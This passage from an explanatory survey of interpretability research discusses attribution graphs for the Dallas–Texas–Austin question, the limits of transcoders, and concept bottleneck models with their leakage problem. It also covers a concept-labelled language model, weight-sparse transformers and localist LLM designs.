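| Suppress "say a capital" | Claude's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

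For the last test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Substitution is a more demanding test than suppression because it has to produce one particular new answer. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the direct route should still have favoured "Austin", but the model named the capital of the substituted state. For places that aren't US states, the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly. They suggest that these places fit less naturally into a computation about states.

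The direct route is less certain than the route through Texas because it may be an artifact of the transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a small logical network whose workings were known, and found that transcoders can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps.

Suppose the first MLP in a two-layer model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and the second turns "Texas" into "Austin". Separate transcoders for each layer need two active features. A cross-layer transcoder can use one feature that responds to "Dallas", writes "Texas" to the first MLP's output and writes "Austin" to the second's. It reproduces both outputs perfectly with half as many active features, so training favours it. The graph then shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, although the model went through Texas.

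Ameisen and colleagues report a similar effect on real prompts. In graphs from the 18-layer model they used to develop the method, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. In one graph, a chain of seven steps among features for Copenhagen shrank to features in the first layer. They consider shorter paths an advantage because these are easier to read, but accept that shortening can hide real steps. Since this bias removes intermediate steps, it gives more reason to doubt the direct path than the one through Texas.

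### How far the two diagrams fit

Both examples resemble Network 2:

| | Bleggs and rubes | Diagnosis | State capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | Colour, shape, texture | Pregnancy, blood pressure, pain | Dallas |
| Category | Blegg or rube | Preeclampsia | Texas |
| Inferred | Luminance, interior | Visual disturbances, protein in urine | Austin |

If the direct path from Dallas to Austin is real, the closest match is the version of Network 2 with the extra link between colour and luminance, because it also had one route through the centre and one around it. A language model doesn't settle into a stable state, so activity can't circulate between the inferred properties as it does in Network 1.

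But Network 2 has nothing that corresponds to the word "capital". Its central unit sends its value to every feature, whatever the question. In the language model, "Texas" alone would favour many words connected with the state. The model answers "Austin" because that word also receives support from the features for saying a capital.

Claude also represents the category with a group of features rather than a single unit. One of the Texas features responds to the state's law and government, which has little to do with finding the capital. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Claude say "during", using 12 prompts that it completes with that word, but no feature was active for all 12. Each feature responded to only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders divided the contexts more finely, just as larger dictionaries split San Francisco into several latents.

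The researchers therefore have to decide which features belong in a box separately for each prompt. They tried several automatic methods, but none produced all the groups they needed. A box labelled "Texas" partly reflects their judgement about which differences matter for the question.

The weights in Network 2 are the same for every object, but an attribution graph applies to only one prompt. A joint review from August 2025 by researchers from five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares such graphs to a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model found the capital of the state containing Dallas, but not how it stores knowledge about cities in general. According to the review, transcoders can also break up geometric structure. For example, other research found that language models represent numbers along a helix, while attribution graphs for addition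 contain separate features for particular combinations of digits.

Each graph also leaves out part of the computation. Error nodes affect other nodes, but nobody can trace what affects them. When a request for malicious code had scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't tell how Claude recognised the request as harmful.

Freezing attention also hides part of the computation. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that Claude answers "B" because a feature marks option B as correct, but not how Claude knew that 1945 was the right year. The graphs normally omit inactive features too, so if Claude ruled out a disease by switching off the features for that disease, the graph for that patient would not show that step.

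Even when a graph looks complete, the substitute may work differently from the model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms give the same result. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in a model and its substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably in later layers.

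Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They chose to publish successful cases, which show that Claude sometimes uses a category as an intermediate step in an inference, but not how often.

### The same step in other models

Other groups could soon check the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free version for public models in May 2025, and users had made more than 7,000 graphs by August. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, wrote its own version and applied it to a simple comparison of numbers in GPT-2. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that the method found interesting structure, but that different substitutes may divide up a computation differently.

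In the most useful replication, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced influence among the MLPs' own units in Llama 3.1 8B, without transcoders. They measured each unit immediately after the nonlinear function, where single units are meaningful axes, whereas many earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, where they are not. On a test of singular and plural verbs, this choice cut the number of units needed to account for the model's behaviour by a factor of about 100. With a better way of measuring influence, about 200 units were enough.

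For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 influential units and picked out 23 with clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Texas group had only two units. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. Changing the "state" group was the only one of the six interventions that didn't alter the top answer. (The researchers chose a suitable strength for each intervention, from −4 to 4 times the normal activity.)

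The units were less specific than their group names. One of the two units in the Dallas group responded mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so neither was a concept node for Dallas.

Across 50 questions of this type, changing the activity of a single unit in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, so that the model said "Texas" instead of "Austin". This suggests that the model had already worked out the state and needed the unit to get from the state to its capital.

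Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features were much better than the model's own units on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison selected units by how active they were, not by their influence on the answer. The Dallas result shows that the Texas step is not an artefact of transcoders, but it doesn't settle whether features or units are better in general.

In a larger test, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features from their descriptions instead of grouping them by hand. They tested Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about capitals, using a separate transcoder for each layer. The intermediate step was a US state in half the questions and a country in the other half. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another automatic method, which groups features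 by how they respond to a set of related prompts.

The automatic method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, the right features were present but the method didn't group them. The language model that formed the groups was also given the question, so it could have produced a group for Texas from the question alone. But as expected, setting a group's activity to zero lowered the probability of Gemma's correct answer, and doubling the activity raised it. Because the researchers used zero and not a negative value, the drop shows that the group's normal activity contributed to the correct answer.

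The automatic groups were also about as easy to interpret as human ones. In one test, a language model was given a description of a group and had to pick the one feature among ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time for groups made by people, 81 per cent for automatic groups of similar size and 22 per cent for random groups. On arithmetic problems, however, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about.

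### When models skip the intermediate step

Capitals are an easy case, and a model doesn't always need the intermediate concept. The Dallas question has the form capital(state(Dallas)). *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) points out that a model might apply the two functions one after the other, which requires representing Texas, or it might learn their combination as a single relation between a city and its state capital, which makes that step unnecessary.

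Going through the state saves storage if the model has to answer many kinds of question. With 1,000 cities in 50 states, the model needs 1,000 facts about which state each city is in and 50 facts about capitals. Storing each city's state capital directly takes only 1,000 facts. But with ten questions about each state, such as its governor and largest river, the model needs 1,500 facts if it goes through the state and 10,000 if it doesn't. A shared category is therefore useful when many properties depend on it, as in Network 2, while a direct connection can take less storage for a single common question.

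*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models often skip the intermediate step and rely on learned associations between the first item and the last. A model forms a hidden representation of the intermediate item when it reasons in steps, but not when it takes this shortcut.

Shortcuts also explain some failed attempts to edit a model's knowledge. Suppose researchers change a model so that it places Dallas in Oklahoma. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it should now answer "Oklahoma City" if it identifies the state first, but it may still answer "Austin" if it has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The survey describes research that traced such failures to "shortcut neurons", which link the first and last items directly.

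A model that does use the intermediate concept has to find it early enough to complete the second step. A network that settles can run for another round, but a language model has a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a model trained on two-step questions by checking which word each layer's activity would make most likely if that layer were the last. The intermediate item had become highly probable by layer 5, which the study identifies as the transition between the two steps. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models fail when the second step starts too late, because the remaining layers don't contain the knowledge needed to complete it.

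The intermediate concept can also be present but too weak to produce the right answer. Patel and colleagues found that doubling its activity raised the probability of the correct answer even on questions that Gemma got wrong.

The concept may also fail to reach the place where the model needs it. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) studied two-step questions in several languages and identified parts of the attention layers that carry an intermediate item the model has found to the position where the answer appears. Whether the model answered correctly in a given language depended on how strongly these parts contributed at that position. Standard attribution graphs would show little of this because they freeze attention, so they can't explain why "Texas" reaches the end of the question in one language and not in another.

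## Networks built with concept units

Designers of a neural network can choose concepts in advance and give each one a unit, which avoids having to search for them later. Nobody assigned a unit to Texas in Claude or Llama, so researchers had to search for the features that represent it and then test whether they had found the right ones. Ordinary image classifiers have assigned units only for their final answers. Some networks also have them for intermediate concepts, such as "black wings", which they use to identify a bird's species.

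### From input to concepts to answer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design in a form that suits almost any modern network. The first part of the network, g, turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into one value for each named concept. The second part, f, computes the answer from those values alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). To convert an ordinary network, a designer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a term to the training loss that pushes each unit's value towards its concept's label. Every training example therefore needs concept labels as well as the right answer, but the finished network needs only the input.

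The two parts can learn in three ways:

- Independently: g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- In sequence: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included.
- Jointly: both parts learn at once by minimising a combined error.

For joint training, the error on each example is

L = L_answer + λ Σ_j L_concept(j)

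where the sum runs over the concepts and λ sets how much they count. If λ is zero, the network is an ordinary one.

The main attraction of these networks is that a person can correct a concept's value. Suppose f grades arthritis of the knee from 0 to 3 as 1.5 × bone spurs + 1 × narrowed joint + 0.5 × calcification. For one x-ray, the three concept units have the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, so the predicted grade is 1.35 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.6, which rounds to 2. A radiologist notices that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and clamps that unit to 0, as in Network 2, leaving the other two unchanged. The prediction drops to 0.25, which rounds to 0.

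### The first comparisons with ordinary networks

Koh and colleagues tested the design on about 36,000 knee x-rays, using ten concepts from radiologists, and on about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. For the ordinary network, the last column shows how well a linear probe could read the concepts from the network's activations.

| Training | Typical error in x-ray grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
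|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not increase the error on x-rays, and increased it by a few percentage points on birds. But the bottleneck models also learned from concept labels, which the ordinary network did not have. A fairer comparison is with a network that learned to predict the concepts as a side task, without having to base its answer on them. Its error on x-rays was 0.425, about the same as the joint model's, and it got 16.2 per cent of the birds wrong, the lowest share of any model compared. The concept labels seem to help whether or not the network has a bottleneck.

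On x-rays, the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the images. But each image came with ten concept labels as well as a grade, so the sequential model used about 2.75 times as many labels (0.25 × 11). On birds, the joint model was slightly better than the ordinary one only when data were scarce.

A simplified analysis in the same paper suggests when concepts save data. In linear regression with d inputs, k concepts and very many examples, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of an ordinary model, is at most

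((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here σ_Y² is the noise in the answers and σ_C² is the noise in the concepts. With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the answers, the ratio rises to about 0.5. So a short list of reliable concepts helps most.

Correcting predicted concepts helped more than the choice of training method. Replacing two of them with their true values cut the typical x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model improved the most, because its second part had learned from true values. A joint model trained with little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01) got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected. For birds, a large gain required corrections to several groups of concepts.

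These corrections came from the data set, not from people using the network. The bird results are especially optimistic because the researchers used a majority vote to give every member of a species the same concept labels. In practice, an observer would make mistakes, and birds of the same species vary.

The bottleneck also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63 per cent of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48 to 50 per cent. Many species share each concept, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training.

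### Units that carry more than their label

A correction makes sense only if the unit means what its label suggests. Concept units usually have values between 0 and 1, and the exact value can carry information beyond the concept, which is called leakage. For example, a unit for black wings might be at 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens. Both values count as "yes", so the unit is perfectly accurate, but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a "young" unit that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict that somebody is male.

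An early study, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), trained models with a single concept unit. When the parts before and after the unit were trained together, the models predicted the answer better than the concept's true label allowed. This did not happen when the first part was trained without reference to the answer, which suggested that separate training might prevent it.

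Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a concept unit can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. They trained concept units for "is a 4" and "is a 5", then trained a second network to decide from these two values whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The digits for this task included no 4s or 5s, so the true concept labels were always "no" and could not help with the task. The second network was still right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The value of the "is a 4" unit depends on how far an image is from the boundary between 4s and everything else, and that distance reflects the shape of the digit.

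In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the answer was "yes" if at least two of them were. The network had units for only two of the concepts. These two agree half the time, which settles the answer. Otherwise, the answer depends on the third. The researchers measured performance as the chance that a random "yes" example gets a higher score than a random "no" example, with ties counting as half. The two true labels alone leave half the "yes" examples and half the "no" examples undecided, so a quarter of the pairs of one "yes" and one "no" example are ties, and the best possible score is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. The jointly trained network scored 0.999 because its two units also carried information about the third concept.

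Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define this kind of leakage as extra mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

leakage = I(predicted concept; answer) − I(true concept; answer)

In the example with three concepts, the true value of one concept gives 0.19 bits about the answer. A unit that also revealed the missing concept would give 0.5 bits, so the leakage would be 0.31 bits. Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage between concepts, which occurs when two predicted concepts share more information than their true values do.

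Because of leakage, accurately correcting a concept unit can cause the model to make a mistake. If a unit's exact value also carries information about the third concept, setting the unit to 1 erases that information. Parisini and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode this in the unit for tumour grade. If it does, a doctor who corrects the grade also unknowingly changes the information about spread that the model uses.

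### Attempts to stop the leak

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on, which makes the crow and the raven identical again. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), this prevents leakage but lowers accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident that rounding is enough. They found that even a modest number of random units captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. Ten meaningless yes-or-no units can sort images into as many as 1,024 groups.

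They also tried making the concept units uncorrelated, without success. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, if u takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, it is uncorrelated with u², even though u determines u².

In a more recent test, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gave each training image the concept labels of another image and retrained several designs. A model that relies on its concepts should then do no better than chance. A model with rounded concepts stayed at or near chance, as did the paper's own design. One "label-free" model, which gets its concept labels without human annotators, remained almost as accurate as with the true labels, so its concept units evidently worked as ordinary hidden units despite their names.

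A low leakage score doesn't prove that a network uses its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found leakage about the answer of 0.052 for the standard bottleneck and 0.098 for concept embedding models, which have more room for extra information because they represent each concept by a whole vector. A third design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

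Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replace the concept units with a written description of the image and train a classifier on the text alone. They call this leak-free by construction because the classifier receives no hidden numbers, but a caption could still leak the answer by naming the species. Since the design has no dedicated units, a person would correct the caption instead of a unit's value.

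### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Leakage happens partly because the concept list is incomplete. If the list omits scales, a strict bottleneck can't reliably recognise reptiles, so training favours any unit that carries the missing information. Designers can add unlabelled units to carry it instead.

Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that correcting a concept may have little effect if the network has a second route to the answer, because that route may already take the concept into account. Mahinpei and colleagues added one unlabelled unit to a network that was missing a concept. The unit didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and it sometimes carried information about the named ones.

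Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the fault lies in the training. His main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, and a model with 500 unlabelled units beside the 22 named ones. With the usual training, such a model almost ignores corrections. He added a term to the training error that measures how wrong the answer is when all 22 concepts are set to their true values. The network then receives reliable concept values during training, so using them is simpler than encoding the same information again in the unlabelled units.

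The resulting model identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, while a strict bottleneck with the same concepts identified 47.6 per cent. It predicted the concepts about as well as the strict model, and corrections now improved its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two strict models that differ only in their random starting values.

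He concludes that critics have not shown that such a model is less interpretable. The comparison of weights is weaker support than it looks, because 500 small weights can matter more together than five large ones. If each of the top five contributes 1 to a species' score and each unlabelled unit contributes 0.05, the unlabelled units contribute 25 of the total of 30. The gain of 26 percentage points shows that the model relies heavily on them. Still, the strict model also can't explain what it has no concepts for, and it misclassifies more than half the birds.

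### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

A list of 112 bird features is manageable, but a list for a language model would have to cover almost everything people write about. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built such a list for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into just over 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator to label text automatically. It labelled more than a trillion tokens, so the concept units learned each concept as the annotator had labelled it.

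Steerling's concept module comes after the main network and just before the layer that scores possible words. Each concept has an activation, like a unit, and adds a direction to the model's activity. An unlabelled part covers what the concepts leave out. A word's score is exactly the sum of these contributions. For example, "Austin" might get 3 from a concept for Texas, 2 from one for capital cities and 1 from the unlabelled part. Setting the Texas concept to zero would lower the score by exactly 3, and no later layers could compensate.

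That position also limits what the concepts can explain. In Claude, the Texas features helped the model arrive at Austin. In Steerling, the named concepts come after the main network, which may already have gone from Dallas to Austin through steps that the concepts don't show. Removing a concept therefore reveals more about how the model puts its conclusions into words than about how it reached them.

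The module accounts for 4 per cent of the model's parameters, or about 320 million. Steerling's average score on standard benchmarks is within about 10 per cent of the scores of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The result shows that a model with named concepts can be useful, but it doesn't measure how much the concepts lower performance. Steerling also generates text differently from many other models, filling in masked words in blocks instead of always predicting the next word.

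### Few connections instead of named concepts

Designers can also encourage dedicated units without listing any concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table. The share they kept shrank during training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread a concept over many units.

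One of their 20 test tasks was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One model does this with a mechanism of just nine connections. A unit in an early layer detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Attention then uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. The second unit is much like the central unit for bleggs and rubes, except that the model learned it during training.

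To test such mechanisms, Gao and colleagues fixed every unit outside them at its average activation, and the model could still do the tasks. When they instead removed only the few units inside them, performance collapsed. On average, the mechanisms were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

Another mechanism counts nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model undercount the brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. But for more complicated tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

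Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied what single weights do. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and had another language model write a rule for those places. They then tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it did not. The rule passed if the first restoration removed at least 75 per cent of the increase in prediction error and the second removed at most 25 per cent. For example, suppose that setting a weight to zero raises the error by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, an 80 per cent reduction, and restoring it everywhere else removes only 10 per cent of the increase, the rule passes.

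On new text, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed. In the cleanest comparison, between two models with the same design and training text, 9.6 per cent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the ordinary one. Sparsity made a large difference, but most of the sparse model's nonzero weights still had no short description.

### Recruiting local blocks

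Hinton and colleagues doubted in 1986 that a brain could find a free unit for each new concept. Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning*, proposes that a language model could recruit new capacity whenever its existing parts are insufficient. The model recruits "blocks", which are groups of positions in the text rather than concept units. A "locality dial" sets the strength of a penalty that encourages attention to stay within a block.

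The paper contains proofs and no experiments. One result limits how much attention can leave the correct block. If the best-matching position inside has a lead of at least δ over all positions outside, the share that leaves is at most a/(1 + a), where

a = (number of positions outside) × e^(−δ/τ)

and τ controls how sharply attention favours good matches. With 1,000 positions outside, the limit is 4 per cent if δ/τ is 10 and 87 per cent if it is 5. The lead is an assumption, however, so the proof shows what follows if the model already prefers the right block. The penalty is also hard to apply as described. It acts on weights that belong to particular positions, while an ordinary transformer uses the same weights at every position.

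Another proof shows that the model must eventually stop adding blocks. It adds one only if doing so lowers its total cost by more than a threshold θ, and the cost can't fall forever. With 1,000 positions and θ = 0.5, the paper's formula allows at most 14 additions. The proof doesn't show that the blocks would correspond to anything meaningful.

Diederich's two experimental papers test the dial but not recruitment. *AILA* (Diederich, 2025) used a two-layer model with blocks of five consecutive words. The table converts the paper's measure of attention into the approximate number of positions that attention spreads over. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

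| Locality setting | Positions attended to | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 41 | 8.51 |
| 0.8 | 129 | 9.81 |
| 0.6 | 141 | 4.65 |
| 0 | 145 | 4.66 |

Diederich highlights the locality setting of 0.6, at which the model predicts as well as it does with no locality, but its attention is also almost as spread out. The absolute accuracy figures are doubtful too. The models predicted the next word correctly up to 85 per cent of the time, which is implausible for such small networks and may mean that they had access to the word they had to predict.

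*Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025) retrained GPT-2 small on a single book, with blocks that followed the meaning of the text. Equal locality in every layer raised perplexity by 22.4 per cent. Concentrating locality in the last layers raised perplexity by only 4.0 per cent, but attention then followed the blocks much less closely, scoring 0.19, compared with 0.51 for equal locality and 0.12 for the ordinary model. In both papers, the loss in performance was small mainly where there was little locality.

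### How fast these networks train

Claims that concepts make learning efficient often rest on accuracy or the number of examples rather than training time. Koh and colleagues' result with a quarter of the x-rays is about the number of examples. The independent method should train faster than the sequential method, since its two parts can train simultaneously instead of one after the other.

Adding Espinosa Zarlenga's extra error term to a concept embedding model lengthened training by about 10 per cent, although little effort had gone into optimising the code. In *AILA*, models with some locality stopped training after four to six passes through the data, compared with six for the ordinary model. However, the two kinds of model had different stopping rules, and Diederich warns that the local models may have settled too early on a poor solution.

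For language models, the best evidence comes from Madsen and colleagues, who trained two types of model with and without the concept module across a 1,000-fold range of computing budgets. They report that the module adds a small, fixed offset and no penalty that grows with scale. The offset is in the exponents that usually describe how model size and data should grow with the budget, so it doesn't translate directly into extra training time. Labelling a trillion tokens takes additional resources. They found no sign that named concepts make a language model learn faster.

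Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models, made by forcing weights to zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. Instead, they have begun to train small sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the activations of the two. In one test, they took the sparse model's unit for whether a quotation mark is single or double, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark.
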